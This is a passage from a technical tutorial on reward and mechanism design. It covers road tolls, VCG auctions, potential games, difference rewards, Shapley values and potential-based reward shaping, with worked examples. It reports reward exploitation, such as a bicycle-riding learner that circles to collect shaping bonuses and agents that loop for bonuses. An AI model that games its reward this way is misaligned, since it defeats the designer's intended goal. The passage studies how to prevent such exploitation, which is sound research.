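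Drivers gain nothing from the toll unless the city returns the money. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while the others spend an hour, so everyone's cost is still one hour. According to *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012), such tolls never reduce drivers' total cost, tolls included, when delays have this simple form. The city can fix this by giving every driver a refund worth a quarter of an hour. The refund is the same on both roads, so it doesn't affect which one drivers choose.

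The city also has to know how much traffic to expect. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) considers a designer who expects a quarter of the full traffic and so sets a toll of 0.25. If all of it arrives, three quarters of the drivers take the narrow road and the average time is about 0.81 hours. A toll that rises with the actual traffic avoids this error. But when traffic is light, everyone should take the narrow road anyway, and the toll doubles drivers' costs without changing which road they take.

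### Payments when only the agents know their values

A city can measure delays, but an auctioneer can't observe what an item is worth to a bidder. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism handles this by asking. Each agent reports its value for every possible outcome, the designer chooses the outcome with the highest reported total, and each agent pays for the harm its presence does to the others:

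payment = best total the others could get without this agent − total the others get in the chosen outcome.

In Garrido-Merchán's example, three bidders compete for items A and B. The designer gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 11.

| Bidder | Value | Others' best without this bidder | Others' total in the chosen outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 for A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
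| 2 | 5 for B | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 for the pair, 0 for one item | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Each bidder does best by reporting its true value. A bidder's net gain is its value plus the others' total reported value in the chosen outcome, minus a term that its report cannot affect. It therefore wants the designer to choose the outcome that maximises its true value plus the others' reported values, and the designer does this if the bidder reports truthfully. If bidder 1 reported 3 instead of 6, the pair would go to bidder 3 and bidder 1 would lose its gain of 2. If bidder 3 reported 12, it would win and pay 11 for items it values at 9.

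The payments don't sum to zero. Here the bidders pay 7 in total, and sharing that money equally among them could give a bidder a reason to misreport. If each received a third, bidder 3 could report 10.9 instead of 9. It would still lose, but the others would pay 10.8 in total, raising its share from 2.33 to 3.6. In other cases the designer has to add money. If a seller values an item at 2 and a buyer values it at 5, the formula charges the buyer 2 and pays the seller 5, so the designer must supply the other 3.

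The guarantee also covers only agents who act alone. If bidders 1 and 2 both report 9, they win both items, and each one's report reduces the other's payment to zero.

### When selfish improvement has to stop

Changing the payoffs is only useful if the agents' behaviour settles down under them. One property that helps is a game potential. This is a single function Φ of everyone's actions that tracks each player's gain from changing its own action:

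uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every pair of its actions and every choice by the others. The prisoner's dilemma has one:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0 | 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2 | 3 |

Either player gains 2 by being the first to defect and 1 by being the second, and Φ rises by the same amounts.

Suppose players in a finite game with a potential Φ take turns, and each changes its action only if it gains by doing so. Every change raises Φ, so play never returns to an earlier outcome, and since there are finitely many outcomes, the changes must stop. They can stop only where no player can gain by changing its action alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Every such game therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (2026) recounts Monderer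 and Shapley's converse, which says that if players always run out of improving moves, some function must rise with every such move, though not necessarily by the amount the player gains.

*Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) proves that a game has an exact potential if and only if, for any two players who each change their action once, the sum of their gains is the same whoever moves first. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection gives 2 + 1 in either order. In matching pennies, moving from two heads to two tails gives +4 if the losing player moves first and −4 if the winning player does. Matching pennies therefore has no exact potential, and players who keep switching actions to improve their own reward cycle through the same outcomes.

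The game with the fast and slow service providers has a potential, but the agents may never settle if they don't take turns switching. If both start on the fast provider and switch at the same time, they meet again on the slow one. They can then switch back together and repeat this forever.

A potential also does not have to measure anything desirable. In the dilemma it is highest at mutual defection, where the players' total is lowest. Pigou's roads have a similar mismatch. With very many drivers, selfish route changes reduce the function x²/2 + (1 − x), because its slope is the narrow road's time minus the wide road's. This function is lowest when everyone takes the narrow road. A toll on the narrow road equal to its current traffic x changes the function to x² + (1 − x), which is the average travel time. Each driver who switches to the road with the lower total of time and toll then reduces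 that average.

In reinforcement learning, "potential" means something different. A shaping potential Ψ is a function of the state that the designer chooses. The designer adds its discounted change, γΨ(next state) − Ψ(current state), to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. This leaves an agent's best policy unchanged. A game potential is a function of the players' actions. It exists for only some sets of payoffs and isn't added to them. If the same players repeat the dilemma, there is only one state, so a shaping potential adds the same number to every outcome, while the game potential still takes the values 0, 2 and 3.

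### The difference reward

A designer who programs the agents can choose their rewards. Let G(a) be the group's result when the agents take the joint action a. If the designer rewards every agent with G, then G is the game's potential function, so an agent that improves its own reward also improves the group's result. But in a large group, G depends mostly on what the others do, so an agent that chooses well may still get a lower reward because many others chose badly.

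David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, looked for rewards that keep the incentives of G with less of this noise. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer start from the general form

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − h(a₋ᵢ),

where h can be any function of the other agents' actions. Like any amount that an agent's own action cannot affect, h cancels when the agent compares two actions. Every agent therefore ranks its actions exactly as it would if it received G, the equilibria are the same, and G is still the game potential.

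This leaves the designer free to choose h to remove noise. A good h should rise and fall with G when the others change their actions. The group's result with agent i's action replaced by a fixed default cᵢ does this, and it gives the difference reward:

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

If the default is to do nothing, the reward is what the group gains from the agent's action. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived.

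In the dilemma, let G be the sum of the two payoffs and let defection be the default action. Row's difference reward for defecting is then always 0, while the reward for cooperating is 1 if Column cooperates and 3 if Column defects. Rewarding Row with G itself already makes cooperation strictly dominant by the same margins, so the subtraction only makes Row's influence on G easier to see.

Like the difference reward, a VCG bidder's net gain is the total value with the bidder minus the total without it. Bidder 1 therefore gains 11 − 9 = 2. VCG computes the total without a bidder by letting the remaining bidders take the freed item, whereas the difference reward keeps the other agents' actions fixed.

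### How much faster agents learn

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the idea on 168 simulated agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors added y · e^(−y/6) to the group's result, an amount that is highest at six visitors. Each agent kept a running estimate of its reward for each night and chose between nights using a softmax rule that became less random over time. The experiment compared three rewards over 50 runs: the group's result, the difference reward with staying away as the default, and an equal share of the chosen night's contribution.

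Agents reached the best outcome with either the difference reward or the group's result as their reward, but they took much longer with the group's result. With seven equally important nights, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long. Agents who received equal shares did poorly, and their results got worse with time. After 2,000 weeks with seven equal nights, the typical group result was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the group's result as the reward, and 3.25 with equal shares.

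The best arrangement puts six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The difference reward keeps agents in this arrangement because an agent on the crowded night contributes almost nothing there, but would lower the group's result by about 0.03 if it joined a night with six visitors. With equal shares, the same move would raise the agent's own reward from almost 0 to about 0.31, so agents keep leaving crowded nights until all seven are equally overcrowded. The difference reward is also easy to compute here. The other six nights cancel out of the calculation, so an agent needs to know only how many people came on its own night.

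All three groups used the same learning settings, which might have suited one reward better than another. In a later experiment with 60 agents and 20 runs, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer chose the best amount of randomness for each reward, and the group's result still performed poorly as a reward. They also tried different defaults. An average over the possible actions worked well throughout, but attending all seven nights worked badly as a default when agents actually attended only a few. The default can affect how easily an agent finds the best action, although it doesn't change which action is best.

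### Rewards that do not add up to the total

Difference rewards generally don't add up to what the group produces. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, agents 1 and 2 each produce 4 alone and agent 3 produces 1. Agents 1 and 2 together produce 11, either of them with agent 3 produces 8, and all three produce 14. If each agent's reward is the group's output minus what the others would produce in its absence, agents 1 and 2 each receive 14 − 8 = 6 and agent 3 receives 14 − 11 = 3, for a total of 15.

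The Shapley value divides the 14 exactly among the agents. Each agent's share is the average of what it adds over all six orders in which the agents could arrive one at a time. Agent 1 adds 4 if it comes first, 7 if it comes second and 6 if it comes last. Each position occurs in two of the six orders, so its share is 17/3, or about 5.67.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
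| Difference reward | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 5.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 14 |

Difference rewards can also add up to less than the total. If two agents both turn up for a job worth 10 that either could do alone, each has a difference reward of 0. This hardly matters when the rewards are numbers inside a program, but a firm that paid its staff this way could end up paying 15 for work worth 14, or nothing for a job worth 10.

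Exact division has drawbacks too. Computing one agent's Shapley value among n agents takes up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons, while computing its difference reward takes one. The Shapley value also gives agents different incentives from G. According to *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014), any rule that always divides the total exactly and guarantees an equilibrium in which no agent randomises is equivalent to a weighted form of the Shapley value. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that this guarantee can fail if agents have private costs of taking part.

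### Estimating what would have happened

The designer has to work out what the group would have achieved if one agent had acted differently. This is easy in the bar example because attendance determines the result. It is harder when agents react to one another, because a term that holds the others' actions fixed may still depend on the agent's own action through their reactions to it.

In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer built a case where difference rewards fail. Each leader had two followers who always copied its choice of night. The leader's difference reward removed the leader's choice but kept the followers' choices, as if they didn't depend on the leader's. They picked payoffs for which leaders who maximised this reward produced the worst group result. They then had the program look for agents whose choices were correlated and give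 each such trio a single difference reward that removed all three agents' choices together. When the program did this at week 500, the group's result jumped to the optimum.

Teams of language models raise the same problem, because each model reads what the others write. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training pairs of models in which a "Thinker" writes reasoning and a "Solver" uses it to answer a mathematics problem. The Thinker's reward is based on the score of the joint answer minus the score when the Solver works alone. Compared with giving both models the joint score, this raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for four base models. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45% on AMC23. The method needs extra runs, and it can't calculate the Solver's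 reward in the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer to score.

Deleting a message also puts later models in a situation they would not normally face. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead replace the message with alternatives from the same model and rerun everything after it. This gives an unbiased estimate if the saved record contains everything that affects the later steps. A two-model team trained this way scored 82.8% on MATH500, averaged over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for teams trained with a shared score and 69.3% for teams trained with a learned prediction of each message's value. Messages are harder to rank reliably in long chains. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, the rankings of opening messages from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-model chain, but were almost pure noise in a ten-model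 chain, with a correlation of 0.01.

### Good incentives and a poor equilibrium

Even perfectly measured difference rewards can leave a group earning less than it could. Suppose robot 1 can photograph crater A, worth 10, or crater B, worth 9. Robot 2 can photograph only A or stay idle, and a second photograph of the same crater adds nothing. If robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is idle, the group earns 10. Robot 1 would earn 9 instead of 10 by moving to B, and robot 2 would add nothing by going to A. Neither robot gains by changing alone, although the group would earn 19 if both changed together.

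Splitting each crater's value equally between the robots that visit it would help. Robot 2 would go to A for a share of 5, and robot 1 would then move to B, where it earns 9 instead of 5. Rewarding both robots with the group's result would not help, because the equilibria would stay the same.

Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, calculated how bad such equilibria can be. Their formulas show that when covering a target twice adds nothing, as in this task, difference rewards guarantee only half of the best possible total. Equal shares guarantee n/(2n − 1) of it with n agents, which is two thirds for two agents and approaches half as the group grows. The best rule that bases each agent's reward on how many others chose the same target guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for any number of agents.

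## Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

A difference reward leaves an agent's ranking of its actions unchanged because the amount it subtracts doesn't depend on what the agent does. Keeping the ranking unchanged is harder when decisions unfold over time, because an agent's earlier actions determine which extra rewards it can collect later. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes this problem in a program trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, which Klassen quotes, the program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

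On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, the program moved about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then the same distance away. It was rewarded for moving closer but not penalised for moving away, so it could keep collecting rewards by circling. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that several well-known failures of reward shaping have this cause, and they found a form of bonus that avoids it.

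### Charging the bonus back

A small example shows both the failure and the remedy. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 starts in state A. It can go straight to a goal, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the task, or go to state B, where it can wait or return to A. All other rewards are 0, so the agent should go straight to the goal.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 every time the agent moves from A to B. A lap from A to B and back takes two steps, so each bonus is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before. Looping forever is worth

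1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26,

which is more than the goal. Even a single lap followed by the goal is worth 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, so the agent always prefers another lap.

The remedy is to add the discounted change in a shaping potential Ψ

F(s, s′) = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, let the potential be 0 at A and at the goal, and 1/0.9, or about 1.11, at B. Moving from A to B then earns 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1, the same bonus as before. But returning to A costs 1.11, and since this happens one step later, the cost is worth exactly 1 at the start of the lap. The loop therefore earns nothing, and going straight to the goal is still worth 5.

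### Why the best policy survives

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that in an MDP with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, adding F for any Ψ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted extra rewards for the three steps are

- γΨ(s₁) − Ψ(s₀),
- γ²Ψ(s₂) − γΨ(s₁),
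- γ³Ψ(s₃) − γ²Ψ(s₂).

Everything cancels except γ³Ψ(s₃) − Ψ(s₀). After N steps, the total is γᴺΨ(s_N) − Ψ(s₀). As N grows, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. The extra rewards therefore add up to −Ψ(s₀), whatever path the agent takes. This changes every policy's total reward from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

The same argument gives the new Q-values. If the agent is in state s and takes action a, the sum starts at s whichever action it chose, so

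Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Ψ(s).

The subtracted amount depends on the state but not on the action, so it cancels when the agent compares actions. The table shows this for the example, assuming the agent acts optimally after its first action.

| State and action | Original Q-value | Extra reward on this step | Q-value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, go to the goal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A, go to B | 4.05 | 1 | 4.05 |
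| B, return to A | 4.5 | −1.11 | 3.39 |
| B, wait | 4.05 | −0.11 | 2.94 |

Going to B earns an immediate bonus of 1, but its Q-value doesn't change because later penalties cancel the bonus. The Q-values of both actions at B fall by 1.11, which is B's potential. Waiting at B adds a penalty of 0.11 per step, which offsets the benefit of delaying the larger, discounted penalty for leaving.

Klassen points out that the formula for Q′ holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.1 still falls short by 0.1 after shaping. This is useful because learning programs often stop at a good policy rather than a perfect one.

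Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives another proof, which counts visits to states. After discounting, the agent gains Ψ(s) each time it arrives at s and loses the same amount when it leaves. These gains and losses cancel except for the loss at the first departure, because the agent did not arrive at its starting state. If the agent starts at A half the time and at B half the time, every policy loses an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.11, or about 0.56.

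### Tasks that end

In a task that ends after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΨ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero. The agent's actions can affect when the task ends and in which state, so this term can change the best policy.

Grześ illustrates this with a choice between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The potential where the agent makes the choice is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets 100 + 9 = 109 for choosing the first state and 900 for choosing the second, so it chooses the second and gives up the real reward. It makes the same choice at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

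Setting the potential of every final state to 0 removes the problem. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the extra reward on the last step, but this only moves the error back by one step. Suppose each route passes through one more state before the end, with a potential of 10 on the first route and 1,000 on the second. On the first route, the agent earns 9 for entering that state and 100 a step later, for a discounted total of 99. On the second, it earns 900 for entering the state and nothing afterwards. With a potential of 0 at the end, the extra reward on the last step is −10 or −1,000, which after discounting exactly cancels the 9 or 900.

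When a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the state the agent is in at that moment is a final state, and its potential must be 0 for that episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it. Grześ also shows that ignoring this condition can create a new Nash equilibrium when several agents learn together.

The one exception is a task without discounting that always ends. There, every final state can have the same potential, because every complete path then gains the same amount. Klassen gives an example with four states in a row and a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 100. The potentials of the four states are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. Going directly from the far end to the goal earns a total of 97 without shaping and 106 with it, and every other route from there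 to the goal also gains 9.

With discounting, even equal final potentials can matter, because a positive one rewards finishing early and a negative one rewards delay. This explains why the corridor robot in the earlier example stopped leaving when it received an extra 0.12 per step in the corridor. A constant reward of 0.12 per step is the shaping reward produced by a potential of −1.2 everywhere, since 0.9 × (−1.2) + 1.2 = 0.12. If the payments continue after the robot exits, this is ordinary shaping and the best policy stays the same. If they stop at the exit, the final state has in effect kept a potential of −1.2 when it should have been 0, and the robot does better by never reaching it.

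### The right discount factor and a bounded potential

The extra reward must also use the learner's discount factor. Suppose the designer leaves γ out and adds Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), with a potential of 10 at B and 0 elsewhere. The agent gains 10 on the way to B and loses 10 on the way back, but the loss comes a step later and is discounted to 9, so each lap has a net value of 1. Looping forever is again worth 5.26, and the agent again abandons the goal.

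If the shaping reward uses a discount factor γ_S and the learner uses γ, then the extra rewards in a task that never ends add up to

−Ψ(s₀) + (γ_S − γ) × [Ψ(s₁) + γΨ(s₂) + γ²Ψ(s₃) + …].

The second part depends on where the agent goes. For each step the agent spends where the potential is high, it receives an extra reward if γ_S is too high and a penalty if γ_S is too low.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the potential must be bounded in tasks that never end. It always is when there are finitely many states, but may not be when there are infinitely many. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential at state n is 1/0.9ⁿ. At each step, the agent can move forward for no reward or stand still for a reward of 0.05. Standing still forever is best, with a total discounted reward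 of 0.5. With shaping, moving forward still earns exactly 0, because the growth of the potential offsets the discount. Standing still at state 0 now brings a penalty of 0.1 per step, which outweighs the reward of 0.05, and the penalty is larger at later states. The agent therefore moves forward forever, so shaping has changed the best policy.

### What other bonuses can do

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a bonus F is not potential-based, then for some transitions and original rewards, adding F makes the agent choose a worse policy. Only potential-based bonuses are therefore safe in every task, but other kinds can still be useful in some tasks. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take the result to mean that every useful bonus must be potential-based.

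The reason can be seen by comparing two routes. Let z be a state where the task ends. An agent at s could go directly to z and collect an extra F(s, z), or go through s′ and collect F(s, s′) + γF(s′, z). Suppose these totals were equal for every s and s′. Setting Ψ(s) = −F(s, z) would then give

F(s, s′) = F(s, z) − γF(s′, z) = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s),

so F would be potential-based. If F is not potential-based, there must therefore be two routes whose extra rewards differ. To build a counterexample, give the agent a choice between just these two routes, and set the original rewards so that the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better. If the advantage is less than the difference in bonuses, adding F reverses the choice. A bonus that depends on the action can fail even more simply, because two actions may lead to the same place but earn different bonuses.

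In a particular task, a bonus that isn't potential-based may do no harm. With a bonus of b for moving from A to B, looping forever is worth b/0.19, which is more than the 5 the goal is worth only if b is above 0.95. A bonus of 0.5 makes looping worth about 2.63, so the agent still goes to the goal. With the same bonus, the agent would loop if the goal were worth 2, or if the discount factor were 0.99, which would make looping worth about 25. A designer who uses such a bonus relies on knowledge of the task that a potential-based bonus doesn't require.

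### The full set of harmless changes

How much further can a designer go with that knowledge? In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues answer this for tasks with known transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. They prove that a new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when there is a function W on states such that, for every state s and action a,

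average of [ new reward + γW(next state) ] ≤ W(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others.

W(s) is the value of state s under the new reward. The designer can choose these values freely, as long as the originally optimal actions achieve them and every other action falls short by any amount. Potential-based shaping is the special case in which the values drop by Ψ(s) and the gap in value between each action and the best one stays the same.

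The condition explains the limit of 0.95 in the looping example. The goal's reward fixes W at 5 for A, and returning to A from B is optimal, so W is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for B. With a bonus of 0.5, going from A to B is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.55, which is less than 5, so the condition holds. With a bonus of 1, it is worth 5.05 and the condition fails.

The designer can use this larger set of changes deliberately only if they know which actions are optimal, which is usually what the learner is supposed to find out. Potential-based shaping does not require this knowledge.

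Preserving more than the optimal policies leaves the designer less freedom. The table summarises results from the same paper.

| What has to stay the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that meets the condition on W |
| The choice probabilities of a softmax agent | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same |
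| Every Q-value | Only moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same |
| The ranking of all gambles over complete histories | Positive rescaling, potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any change to transitions that cannot occur in the task |

The softmax agent in the table uses optimal Q-values and has a fixed amount of randomness. Rescaling is missing from its row because it changes the agent's choice probabilities, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

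These results assume that the transition probabilities stay the same, and some of the changes become dangerous when they don't. The corridor robot, for example, succeeds in 80% of its attempts to walk and receives an average reward of 0.8 per attempt. The designer could instead give it −1 for each success and 8 for each failure, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 8 is also 0.8. The robot would still walk to the exit. But if a better floor raised the success rate to 90%, the average reward per attempt would fall to −0.1, and the robot would do better to wait forever. Skalse and colleagues prove that changes of this kind can give an action any average reward once its transition probabilities differ from those the designer assumed. This matters when engineers train a robot in simulation and then use it in the real world, where the transitions are never quite the same. Potential-based shaping avoids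 this risk because its guarantee holds for any transition probabilities.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. The formula for Q′ suggests setting each state's potential to its value under the best policy. Every state then has an optimal value of 0 after shaping, which Klassen notes would make learning easy.

In the looping example, this gives potentials of 5 at A, 4.5 at B and 0 at the goal. The total reward for moving from A to the goal is then 5 + 0 − 5 = 0, while moving from A to B gives 0.9 × 4.5 − 5 = −0.95. At B, returning to A gives 0 and waiting gives −0.45. The agent can now find the best action in every state from the immediate reward alone. A designer who knew the exact values would not need a learner, but a rough estimate can still provide some of the benefit.

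Ng, Harada and Russell tested such estimates on a square grid. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. It can try to move in any of the four directions. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. Random moves gain nothing on average in the middle of the grid, so each attempt to approach the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress. This gives the estimate

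Ψ₀(s) = −(steps from s to the goal) / 0.8,

where the number of steps counts horizontal and vertical moves. On a ten-by-ten grid, for example, the corners are 18 steps apart, so the starting state has a potential of −22.5.

The researchers compared learning without shaping, with Ψ₀, and with half of Ψ₀. The next table shows the calculation of the average immediate reward for an attempted move away from the edges of the grid.

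| Potential | Attempt to move towards the goal | Attempt to move away |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half of Ψ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Ψ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Either potential gives good moves a higher reward than bad ones from the first step. Without shaping, the agent can't tell them apart until it has found the goal and the goal's reward has propagated back through its value estimates.

They also tested a grid where the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state records how many flags the agent has collected. Suppose the whole task takes about t steps and the flags are evenly spaced. An agent that has collected n flags is, on average, halfway to its next target, so the estimate of its value is

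Ψ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5.

This is −0.9t at the start and −0.1t after the fourth flag. Each flag therefore earns a bonus of 0.2t, and moving between flags earns nothing extra. The agent can't put a flag back and collect it again, so it can't exploit even this crude bonus. The experiment also included a more finely tuned estimate.

Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. However, both grids they tested had an obvious measure of progress. An engineer who can't estimate how far the agent is from finishing has less information for designing a potential.

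### Shaping as a starting guess

For learners that keep a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping can be understood more simply as a change to the table's starting values. Wiewiora proved that the two have the same effect in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003).

The proof concerns Q-learning, a standard method that starts with a guess for every Q-value and corrects it after each step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the error in its estimate is

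error = r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a).

The agent then adds a fraction of this error, called the learning rate, to Q(s, a).

Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other does not, but its Q-values in every state s start higher by Ψ(s). Suppose both have the same experience. For the learner with shaping, the error is

r + γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a).

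For the other learner, every Q-value in s′ is higher by Ψ(s′), which adds γΨ(s′) to the error, and Q(s, a) is higher by Ψ(s), which subtracts Ψ(s) from it. The two errors are identical, so both learners make the same correction and the gap between their tables stays at Ψ(s) after every step.

The looping example shows this with a learning rate of 0.5 and the original potentials of 0 at A and 1.11 at B. The agent first moves from A to B, then back to A.

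| | With shaping | Without shaping, higher starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Q-value of going to B | 0 | 0 |
| Starting Q-value of returning to A | 0 | 1.11 |
| Error after moving to B | 1 | 1 |
| New Q-value of going to B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error after returning to A | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| New Q-value of returning to A | −0.33 | 0.78 |

The learners also behave the same way if they choose actions based on the differences between Q-values in a state. This includes learners that always take the action with the highest Q-value, those that usually take it but occasionally choose at random, and those that use a softmax rule.

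An engineer whose learner uses a table can get the same effect more simply by setting the starting values and leaving the rewards unchanged. This equivalence also shows that potential-based shaping gives the agent a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects, rather than a lasting instruction.

A bad guess can still make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks where an agent has to find a goal. If the starting Q-values are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because an agent that overestimates untried actions keeps trying them. In the grid experiment, starting every Q-value at 0 is optimistic, since all the true values are negative. A potential that doubled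 the estimated distance to the goal would make the start pessimistic without changing the best policy.

The equivalence extends to several related learning methods, including Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. It is less useful when there are too many states for a table and the agent has to estimate Q-values with a neural network or another formula. An engineer then can't fill in a starting value for each state but can still use a potential to shape the rewards, so Wiewiora suggests that shaping may have an added benefit in such cases. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks at all. One sign that it may not is that adding a constant to the potential, which should not affect the best policy, measurably changed how well shaping worked in experiments by Müller and Kudenko.

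## Shaping that changes during training, and its effect on learning speed

The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy assumes a fixed potential that depends only on the state. Designers often want more flexibility, such as recommending actions rather than states, or shrinking a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places as the agent gets to know them. Researchers have extended the guarantee to such cases, but each extension adds a condition that is easy to break. Even when shaping preserves the best policy, a badly chosen potential can make the agent take longer to find it than it would without shaping.

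### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the designer change the potential while the agent learns. If Ψₜ is the potential at time t, moving from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΨₜ₊₁(s′) − Ψₜ(s).

The extra rewards still cancel down to −Ψ₀(s₀), under the same conditions on bounds and final states as before.

The cancellation fails if the potential used when the agent leaves a state differs from the one used when it arrived. In the earlier looping example, the agent gains 1 for moving from A to B and loses 1.11 for returning. Suppose the designer lowers B's potential to 0 while the agent is there. The penalty for leaving should still be 1.11. If it is calculated from the new potential, it falls to 0 and the agent keeps the bonus, so a detour through B again earns more than going straight to the goal.

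Devlin and Kudenko also showed that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to changing the starting Q-values, because a learner sets those only once. Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee covers only a larger decision problem whose states include those estimates, and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

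A potential can also depend on the history of states the agent has visited, instead of only the current state. Okudo and Yamada (2021) proved in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't change the best policy. Like the current state, the history doesn't depend on the agent's next action. They set the potential to a constant times the number of subgoals reached so far. A simpler design gives a high potential only to the subgoal states, but the agent loses the bonus as soon as it moves on. With subgoals collected from human participants, the history-based potential led to faster learning than the simpler design in a four-room maze, a pinball game and a robot picking task.

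### Potentials that recommend actions

To recommend an action, the designer can define the potential on pairs of states and actions:

F = γΨ(s′, a′) − Ψ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The extra rewards cancel as before, but the amount left over now depends on the first action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Ψ(s, a).

The agent therefore has to add the potential back when choosing an action, taking the one with the highest Q′(s, a) + Ψ(s, a). Otherwise the advice makes the agent less likely to take the recommended action. At A in the example, the Q-value is 5 for going to the goal and 4.05 for going to B. If the designer recommends the goal with a potential of 2, the learned Q-value for going there falls to 3, and an agent that compares only learned Q-values will go to B. Adding the 2 back brings the value to 5 again, so the agent goes to the goal.

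### Turning advice into a potential

Teachers usually find it easier to reward a good action than to write down a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed a way to convert any such rewards into a changing potential. The agent learns the potential alongside its Q-values, treating the teacher's reward as a cost. After each step, it adds a fraction of the following error to Ψ(s, a):

error = −advice(s, a) + γΨ(s′, a′) − Ψ(s, a).

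Once the potential settles, this error averages 0, so γΨ(s′, a′) − Ψ(s, a) equals the advice on average. The agent therefore receives the teacher's reward as a potential-based bonus. Harutyunyan and co-authors argued that the agent only had to add back the initial potential. If that potential started at 0, the agent could skip this step.

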